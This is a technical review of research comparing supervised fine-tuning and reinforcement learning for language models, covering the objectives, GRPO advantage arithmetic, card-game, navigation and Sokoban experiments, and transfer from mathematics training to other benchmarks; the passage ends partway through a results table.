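# Whether reinforcement-learning fine-tuning generalises differently from supervised fine-tuning

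## The two training methods and what their objectives lead one to expect

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, using a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The two main methods for adapting the base model by further training, or fine-tuning, are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model imitates example answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

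In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leads a model to memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning (RL) helps it generalise to problems unlike those in training. Much later work has tried to find out when this holds. RL also requires a far larger investment in infrastructure than SFT, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook on fine-tuning, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

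Both methods start from a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge. Lambert gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms. The base model already contained the fact but lacked the habit of answering a question. The results of experiments on SFT and RL conflict partly over how much fine-tuning can add beyond such habits.

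### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs a set of prompts, each with a reference answer that a person or another model has written. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer. For a prompt x and a reference answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this loss is

loss = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

A token in the reference answer adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9, 2.30 at probability 0.1, and 4.61 at 0.01. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives the whole reference answer probability 1. Lambert points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The data differ, and developers usually leave prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

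The supervised fine-tuning loss has no term for correctness. In a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, the token for the result enters the sum in the same way as an incidental choice of "so" over "hence". Giving probability to a different correct solution does not lower the loss, because that probability is taken from the reference solution.

SFT also creates a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts each token of a reference answer from the tokens before it. In use, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likens SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system learns from an expert's demonstrations without any reward. A known weakness of behaviour cloning is that errors compound, because one error puts the system in a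 situation that the expert never demonstrated, where another error is more likely.

### Reinforcement learning

RL does without the reference answer. The model samples a complete answer, or rollout, and something outside the model scores it. In RL from human feedback (RLHF) the scorer is a second network, the reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a program checks the answer, for instance against a known number or a set of tests, and typically returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The objective is the expected reward:

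J = E[r(x, y)], where the model itself samples y from p(y | x)

A checker that returns 0 or 1 offers no slope to follow, so training cannot improve an answer by differentiating the reward. The policy gradient gets round this. Expected reward is a sum over all possible answers of the probability of each answer times its reward, and only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

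∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log p(y | x)]

The last form is an average over the model's own answers, so it can be estimated by sampling some of them. For each sampled answer, training finds the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward.

SFT moves the model along the same kind of vector, ∇log p(y | x), with the reference answer as y. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this to write both methods as one formula that varies only in the source of the answers and the coefficient that multiplies each answer's gradient. In SFT the answers come from a fixed dataset and every coefficient is 1. In RL the answers come from the model, and the coefficient depends on the reward and may be negative. Any difference in what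 the two methods teach from the same prompts must therefore come from the answers or their coefficients.

Negative coefficients arise because RL algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. The result is called the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

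### One update by hand

Many of the experiments on reasoning use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the baseline with an additional network of about the same size as the model in training. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

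advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. With k right answers among G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8 = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so training reinforces a slip in the third line of a correct solution as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

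| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer to a hard problem is strongly reinforced, and a single wrong answer to an easy one is strongly discouraged. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The denominator is also zero in this case, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to it.

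Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general version of this. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update for one prompt equals the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average direction of the right answers and the average direction of the wrong ones. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, which matches the total weight of the right answers, 2 × 1.73/8. The wrong answers have the same total weight, 6 × 0.58/8, with the opposite sign. The standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are right.

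Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its eight answers are all right or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for p = 0.5, 10% for p = 0.25 and 66% for p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44%, using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. The model's answers to these prompts can still change, because updates from other prompts alter the same parameters. But if the model never solves a problem, training on that problem doesn't directly help it learn to do so.

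One of the two restraints GRPO adds is clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% and a token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it, the objective stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 0.12. Clipping has an effect only if training makes several updates from the same batch, because the probabilities have not yet moved at the first update. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect in its training.

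The other restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and a frozen earlier copy of it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q, as the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 before training, and 0.9 and 0.1 after, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The divergence of the old from the new is 0.51, so one has to state the direction. Lambert reports that many RL set-ups for reasoning now switch this penalty off, so a given experiment may not use it.

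### Whose answers the model learns from

Answers from the model being trained are on-policy data. Answers from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model or an old copy of the same model, are off-policy. SFT normally uses off-policy data and GRPO on-policy data, but this pairing is a convention. A developer can sample answers from the model, keep the correct ones and run ordinary SFT on them, a method *DeepSeekMath* calls rejection sampling fine-tuning.

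*DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One sampled all the answers from the initial model, and the other drew fresh samples from the current model as training went on. They did about equally well at first, but training on fresh samples later did clearly better on both benchmarks. GRPO, which also makes bad answers less likely and scales each update by the reward, did better still. The comparison covers only accuracy in mathematics, but it shows that RL and SFT differ in at least two ways, the source of the answers and the use of negative examples, and that each can affect the result separately.

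### What "generalises" can mean

An in-distribution test uses new problems of the same kind as those in training. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from those in training, and it is essential to state how, because the difference may be slight or enormous. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, applied RL only to questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and counted all other benchmarks as out-of-domain. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark. But the earlier SFT stage had included Chinese school mathematics, so the model had already trained on problems of a similar kind to those in CMATH. The study also did not continue SFT on the same questions for comparison, so the gain does not show whether RL generalises differently from SFT.

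Theoretical work often uses "generalisation" in a narrower sense, to mean performance on fresh samples from the training distribution. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a generalisation bound for RLHF that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, under conditions that include a linear reward model. This bound does not cover changes of task or show that SFT would do worse.

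In the dispute over SFT and RL, "generalises" covers three questions that need separate answers:

- Can the model follow changed instructions? It has learned a task under one set of rules, and the test states different rules in the prompt.
- Does it gain on untrained subjects? Improvement of this kind is transfer, for example when training on mathematics raises scores in law or chemistry.
- Does it keep its old abilities? The loss of something the model could do before fine-tuning is forgetting.

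A method might do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that barely moves from its starting point will forget little, but it may gain nothing on untrained subjects. A model could handle a changed rule in a card game and still be worse at translation than it was before fine-tuning.

### The arguments from the objectives

One can argue from their objectives alone that the two methods should generalise differently. SFT scores the model on reproducing reference answers, so a model that has memorised them gets a perfect score whether or not it has learned how to derive them. On this argument, SFT should lead the model to memorise answers, which will fail when the rules change.

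This argument assumes that training will lead the model to store the answers. Learning the procedure behind the answers would also lower the loss, and nothing in the formula favours either. Which is easier to learn presumably depends on the number and variety of examples, how often training passes over them, and whether they show their working. Since pretraining uses the same loss, the argument also needs a premise about the fine-tuning data, for instance that the examples are few and narrow.

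In RL, a checker gives full marks to any route that ends in the right answer, so the reward doesn't favour one particular wording. Updates are also weighted by advantages, so a phrase that is equally common in right and wrong answers gets pushed up about as much as it gets pushed down, and the pushes cancel on average. Training should then reinforce whatever separates right answers from wrong ones, which ought to be the ability to solve the problem. Lambert offers a related intuition for RLHF, which is that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards specific text, whereas RLHF works on whole responses, indicates which is better and supplies negative feedback.

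The main assumption here is that whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on the training problems also does so on other problems. The reward is computed only on the training prompts, under the training rules. If every answer in the training set is a small whole number, a tendency to guess small whole numbers also earns reward, though it will be useless on other problems. The argument also depends on the reward tracking correctness and on the model already succeeding sometimes. If it never succeeded, all the answers in each group would be wrong, and comparing them would teach the model nothing.

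There is also reason to expect RL to cause less forgetting than SFT. RL reinforces answers that the model was already fairly likely to give, so each update should be a modest shift within its existing behaviour, whereas SFT may push the model towards text that it would almost never have written. This holds only if small changes in behaviour on the training prompts mean small changes on other prompts, which does not follow from the formulas. The argument also depends on the reference answers being unlike the model's own, so it is weaker if SFT uses answers that the model wrote itself.

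### An earlier comparison, on summaries and instructions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT and RLHF on two tasks, starting from LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. In the first task, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and were tested out of distribution on news articles. In the second, they learned to follow instructions and were tested out of distribution on two sets of prompts. One was a mix of instructions from other datasets, and the other was a harder set in which each prompt contained several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, compared each output with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

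RLHF beat SFT on every test, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. People usually cite this result, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation than it sounds, because a model that is better everywhere will also be better out of distribution. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared the generalisation gap, which is the drop in score from the in-distribution test to the out-of-distribution test. The gap was about the same for both methods on summaries and on the mixed instructions, although in direct comparisons on the mixed instructions, RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by roughly 3.5% out of distribution. RLHF held up much better only on the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF may have an advantage where the shift is large, and call the results "mixed" after accounting for in-distribution performance.

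This was also not a clean test of the two objectives, because the RLHF models started from the SFT models and used extra information, which in the summary task was about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. The study included a third method to separate the effect of that information from the effect of RL. This method draws 16 answers from the SFT model, without training it further, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It beat RLHF on summaries, both in and out of distribution, but did worse than RLHF on instructions. So at least some of the gain over SFT seems to come from having a good reward model, whether or not it is used for RL.

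RLHF also made the models' outputs less varied. For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries and measured how much they differed. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT ones in wording and meaning, but there was no real difference in how often their sentences contradicted or implied one another. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF. Less variety means fewer distinct attempts at a hard problem, which later became important in work on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced both performance and variety, even though the penalty holds the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

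## The card game and street navigation experiments

Chu and colleagues tested their claim on a card game and a street navigation task, changing one rule of each between training and test. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta that accepts text and images. They first gave the model some SFT so that it would answer in a format a program could read. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL using PPO, and compared copies that had used the same amount of computation.

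### The two tasks

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. Its answer lists the cards, then their values, then the formula. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt states the rule in both cases.

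Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* and give the example of the hand 1, 3, king, 6. If the king counts as 10, then (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. If it counts as 13, the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3. The test therefore requires the model to read a different value for the king and to do arithmetic with a number that never came up in training.

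The navigation task uses V-IRL, an environment built from real street views, with 1,000 training routes in New York. At each point on a route, the model receives a list of directions and outputs an action: go forward, turn or stop. In training it gives each turn as a compass point, and in the test as "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". This change is much milder than the one in the card game, because the prompt typically contains both the old answer and the new one. For example, if a direction reads "Turn right to face north", the model only has to switch from "north" to "right" to follow the new instructions, which takes no new spatial reasoning.

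Each task has a text version and a picture version. In the picture version, the model receives images of the cards or the street instead of a written description.

### How the two copies trained

In the card game, the model has up to five attempts at each hand, and after each wrong formula the checker's message is added to the prompt. A hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The reward is 5 for a correct formula, −1 for a valid formula that does not equal 24, −2 for one that uses numbers not in the hand, and −3 for anything else. In navigation, the model has two attempts at each step and receives a reward of 1 or −1.

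In RL, the model therefore practised revising wrong answers, whereas the SFT examples paired each prompt with an immediate correct answer. To test whether this explained the results, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on examples that included mistakes and checker messages. Performance under the new card rule still fell, and they attributed this to SFT itself rather than its data. But all of these examples used the same card rule, so they lacked the variation in rules that the test required the model to handle.

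To equalise computation, the study counts 6 operations per parameter for each token the model trains on and 2 for each token it processes while generating answers. In the card game, RL processes about six tokens in generation for every one it trains on, so each training token requires 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 operations per parameter in RL and 6 in SFT. After the shared start, the SFT copy therefore trained on three times as many tokens as the RL copy. This comparison is fair for someone choosing a method with limited computation, but it also gives SFT three times the opportunity to overspecialise.

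### Results under changed rules

The table gives the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of individual steps that were correct in navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

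In all four cases, RL raised the model's starting score and SFT lowered it. Most of the gap between them comes from SFT's decline, so the results give much more support to the claim that SFT memorises than to the claim that RL generalises. In the text card game, RL finished 11.6 points ahead, having gained 3.5 points while SFT lost 8.1. SFT's decline accounts for 88% of the gap in text navigation, 78% in picture navigation and 65% in the picture card game.

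RL's gain in the text card game is small enough to be chance. Jin and colleagues used 234 test hands, and the original study's percentages are consistent with the same number, which would mean 27 hands solved at the start, 35 after RL and 8 after SFT. If the original study did use 234 hands, RL gained eight, which is about one standard error, while SFT lost nineteen, which is more than three. RL gained on all four tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the card results alone would not be enough to support the claim.

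The 1.3% score in navigation probably overstates how much the model had lost. A route ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the routes printed in the paper all begin with a turn. A model that kept using compass words for turns would therefore score close to zero, even though it should still be able to get many later steps right, because "forward" is a correct move under both sets of instructions.

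In the card game's test prompts, as Chu and colleagues print them, one line gives the face cards their new values of 11, 12 and 13, but a later line about the output format still gives their value as 10. This may only be a slip in the printed figure. Jin and colleagues used a template with the same rule in both places, and SFT still declined in their replication, so the contradiction can't be the main cause of the decline.

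### Results with changed images

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the visual input. In the card game, they trained the model on black suits and tested it on red suits. RL raised the share of hands solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they trained in New York and tested on an existing benchmark of routes in nine cities worldwide. The model scored 16.7% before fine-tuning, 77.8% after RL and 11.1% after SFT. The best earlier system, which combined two models and relied on hand-written prompts, had scored 44.0%.

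Here most of the gap does come from RL's gains, so this is the study's best evidence that RL adds something. But the navigation benchmark has only 18 routes, and the three scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 of them. In the picture card game, SFT did poorly even with the black cards used in training. None of ten further runs with other learning rates, some with parts of the model frozen, scored much above 30% in training conditions. Since the model never learned to play well with black cards, its low score on red cards is weak evidence of memorisation.

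RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues call this a by-product of RL's better generalisation. But the reward in the picture version included a penalty of 1.5 for misreading the cards, so RL trained this skill directly.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such gains in a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained it with GRPO on four tasks, including a card game and navigation in simulated rooms, and then asked it separate questions about images, such as what number was on a card. RL raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 points, while SFT on expert demonstrations did not raise it.

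They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal activations. In the card game, a probe on the vision encoder, the part that converts an image into input for the language model, was at least 97.8% accurate from the start. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the same kind of probe stayed between 21% and 24% accurate throughout RL, but a probe on a middle layer of the language model improved from 48% to 64%. The language model's attention to the image also increased slightly. When Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount of extra attention to the image in the untrained model, they recovered part of the gain. RL seems to have taught the model to make better use of the information its vision encoder already supplied.

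### Where RL failed

RL worked only from a suitable starting point. When Chu and colleagues ran it on the text card game without the initial SFT, every run failed to improve. The model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not score, and in one printed example it began a Python program to search for the formula. RL also failed to restore performance when it started from a copy that SFT had overtrained, which got less than 1% of steps correct under the new directions. In a printed example of this kind of overfitting, the model answers "northwest" where the prompt allows only left and right.

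RL's gain also grew with the number of attempts the model was allowed. With the same computation, the gain under the new card rule was 0.48 percentage points with one verification step (about one hand in the 234-hand test), 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. So the advantage in the text card game depended almost entirely on the model getting feedback and trying again, which is a narrower ability than "generalises" suggests.

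### When to stop supervised fine-tuning

The original comparison evaluates SFT after long training. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an early draft of the replication, tracks performance on the card game throughout SFT. Llama's score under the new rule rose to 17.52% early in SFT, fell to 8.97% by the end, and recovered to 15.38% after RL. The corresponding scores for Qwen-2.5-7B were 19.67%, 17.09% and 19.66%. Accuracy under the training rule kept rising during SFT, so an ordinary validation test would not have revealed this decline.

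On this account, RL mostly restores what the model lost late in SFT. In the fuller version, Jin and colleagues found that this works only from a middle range of checkpoints. They ran GRPO from sixteen checkpoints of Qwen's SFT. RL raised the score under the new rule when it started from any of the eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it when it started from any of the three earlier or five later ones. The best score after RL was 19.67%, the same as the best score from SFT alone.

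They attribute the range to the balance of rewards. In the main Llama experiment, RL helped when the SFT model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule, so that its rollouts contained a good mix of successes and failures. We would expect this from how advantages are calculated.

However, requiring RL to beat the best SFT checkpoint is a harsher test than it seems, because researchers can only find that checkpoint by testing on the new rule, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Qwen's drop in performance during SFT amounts to only six hands out of 234. The Llama result is more reliable, and it undermines the idea that SFT can only memorise, because the same SFT run first improved performance under the new rule and later ruined it.

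### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

More training on a card game can make a model worse at the same game when the king has a different value. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that this happens because the training prompt never changes. If every training prompt says the king counts as 10, the model can reduce its loss just as well by ignoring that sentence as by reading it, and it goes on ignoring the sentence when the value changes. They call this explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

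They tested it on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a grid. The training puzzles had a 6 × 6 grid with one box, and the model answered with "up", "down", "left" or "right". In the tests, the prompt replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, which the model had to use instead. After SFT on plain answers, Qwen's success rate was 98% and Llama's was 92% in training conditions, but both scored 0% under every new set of names.

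A score of zero could mean that the model can no longer solve the puzzle, or that it solves the puzzle but answers with the old names for the moves. To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment", where the prompt gives the new instructions but the checker still scores by the old ones. A model that follows the prompt should fail there. The SFT models succeeded 93% of the time for Qwen and 90% for Llama, so they had kept almost all their skill at Sokoban and were still using the old names.

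Llama behaved the same way in the card game. It solved 71% of hands under the training rule, none when the prompt made face cards count as 5, and 68% in the fake environment. Qwen's score, however, fell from 61% to 23% when face cards counted as 5 and was only 1% in the fake environment, so still applying the old rule can't explain the drop.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain the RL half of the original contrast. RL trains on the same unchanging prompt, and its reward likewise doesn't depend on whether the model reads the rule. If RL preserves the habit of reading instructions, it must do so for another reason, perhaps because it changes the model so little.

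### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

If the unchanging prompt is the problem, varying it should help. Lin and colleagues named the four moves in each Sokoban example with random words, explained by a key in the prompt, and trained models on the card game with several different values for the face cards. They also tried replacing plain answers with chain-of-thought examples, which show the reasoning before the answer. For comparison, they ran GRPO on models after ten steps of SFT on reasoning examples.

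The Sokoban results are success rates in per cent, with Qwen first and Llama second. The hardest test has a 10 × 10 grid and two boxes.

| Training | As trained | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Hardest | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain answers | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 93 / 90 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 9 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 32 |
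| SFT, both | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 40 / 30 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

Varied prompts raised SFT's score under new names from 0% to between 84% and 92%, with no change to the loss function. They did not help with harder puzzles, where reasoning examples were more useful. A penalty for moving away from the original model also restored some ability to follow new names, but less than varied prompts did.

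In the card game, the "11, 12, 13" column uses the rule change from the original study. In the "14–19" column, at least one card has a value in that range.

| Training | As trained | Face cards = 5 | 11, 12, 13 | 14–19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain answers | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 68 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
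| SFT, reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, both | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 | 5 / 0 |

Varied prompts alone barely improved success on the test that started the dispute, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. It stayed at 6% or 7%, even though the models had learned to read the rule, as the column for face cards worth 5 shows. The two tests differ in whether the numbers are familiar. When face cards are worth 5, every hand contains only numbers from 1 to 10, which the model has seen many times.

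The training data may have included the same combinations. Four numbers from 1 to 10 can form only 715 different sets, ignoring order, and Lin and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples. A model could do well by recalling a formula for each set, but it would then fail when a 13 appeared. If this is what happened, the models trained on plain answers did memorise something, and the frozen prompt was a separate problem. Reasoning examples removed most of the difficulty, presumably because they taught the models to search for a formula, which also works with larger numbers.

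### How strong the reply is

The reply shows that SFT can generalise to changed rules in these games, but it is less convincing evidence that SFT does as well as RL. It covers only two tasks and two models. Lin and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report for each method by its average score across the test conditions, which a developer facing an unknown change could not do.

The RL baseline for Sokoban was also weak. Llama solved only 43% of the puzzles it trained on, so its poor results elsewhere are weak evidence about generalisation. The reward function may partly explain the low score. It gave the full reward for choosing the same move as an expert solution and at most a tenth of that for any other move. This made RL a kind of imitation and removed the advantage of being able to reward any route that solves the puzzle.

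RL also never had the varied prompts, so it can't be compared like for like with the best SFT row. The row for SFT on reasoning examples alone is a closer comparison, because both methods saw only one rule. In the card game, this kind of SFT beat RL on every changed test for Qwen, and on all but the five-card hands for Llama, where RL won by 37% to 18%. In Sokoban with new names, Qwen did better with SFT on numbers (80% to 69%) and with RL on symbols (55% to 22%).

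The reasoning examples in this comparison came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same task. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. Through SFT, two other models then learned a way of reasoning that RL had helped to shape. The card results therefore show that models can learn a procedure that works under new rules by imitation, but not that SFT would have found the procedure without RL. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, likewise used answers from an RL-trained model as SFT data in mathematics.

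### Related experiments from 2026

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar collapse of SFT on narrow data. It describes training Llama-3.1-8B on a single task and testing it on a wider suite. All three recipes that included SFT ended below the untrained model, and all three that used only RL ended above it. The SFT models had learned the training task's answer format so thoroughly that they produced gibberish when other tasks required different formats. This resembles the frozen prompt, with the answer format fixed as well as the wording of the rule. RL after SFT repaired only part of the damage and did worse than RL alone. Chu and colleagues found the reverse with a model that could not produce usable answers without SFT.

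The results for robot control are less clear-cut. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports reproducing an earlier study in which RL succeeded in about 75% of unfamiliar situations and SFT in about 55%. But RL also led in familiar situations, by about 94% to 78%, so the drop from familiar to unfamiliar was 19 points for RL and 23 for SFT. Most of RL's lead in unfamiliar situations was therefore already present in familiar ones, as with the summaries that Kirk and colleagues studied.

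Variety in the SFT data also affects how well a model generalises after RL. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studies models that work by typing commands into a computer. Qwen3-8B did worst when it had RL without any SFT. Narrow and diverse SFT data led to similar scores before RL, but the model trained on diverse data scored much higher afterwards. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for Sokoban puzzles. Two copies of the open model OLMo3-7B had identical RL after SFT on different sets of solutions. With 64 attempts at each new puzzle, the copy trained on diverse solutions solved 53.6% of the puzzles, while the copy trained on similar solutions solved 31.4%.

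## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

The card game and navigation experiments tested whether a model can follow changed instructions. Studies of transfer mostly train a model on mathematics, because a program can check the answers, and then test it on other subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that RL on mathematics also improved a model at other tasks, while SFT on the same problems made it much worse at some of them, such as following instructions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, later got SFT to transfer to other tasks by training for longer, and Hou and colleagues (2026) did so by using more answers to each problem. Some of the test scores are too low to reflect ability alone, which makes the results harder to interpret.

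### An audit of released models

Huan and colleagues began by testing more than 20 existing models on twelve benchmarks, in three groups:

- Mathematics: MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and three sets of competition problems, AIME24, AIME25 and OlympiadBench.
- Other reasoning: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists).
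- Non-reasoning: CoQA (questions about a passage in a conversation), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), HaluEval (spotting made-up information) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

They summarised the results in a Transferability Index:

gain in a group = average over its tests of (score after training − score before) / score before

index for a group = 100 × gain in that group / gain in mathematics

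An index of 50 means a model's relative gain on a group of tests was half its gain in mathematics. If the model improved at mathematics, a negative index means it got worse on those tests. All nine SFT models in the published table have a negative index for non-reasoning tests, and five of the six RL models have a positive one.

These models also differ in their starting points, however. All six RL models started from base models. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions, so their scores had further to fall. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Their final IFEval scores were close, but the SFT model has a non-reasoning index of −34.6 and the RL model +11.4.

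The index also magnifies small changes in low scores. Llama-3.1-8B has an index of +76.1 for non-reasoning tests after RL because its CoQA score rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, which counts as a gain of 250%. Without CoQA, the index would be about −15. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, the best SFT model and the only RL model have nearly the same index, at −6.7 and −6.8.

### One base model trained both ways

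The controlled experiment is better evidence. Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write the example answers and kept only those with the right result. They trained one copy on answers written in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before its answer, and another on answers written with that mode off. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The table gives scores in per cent.

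| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
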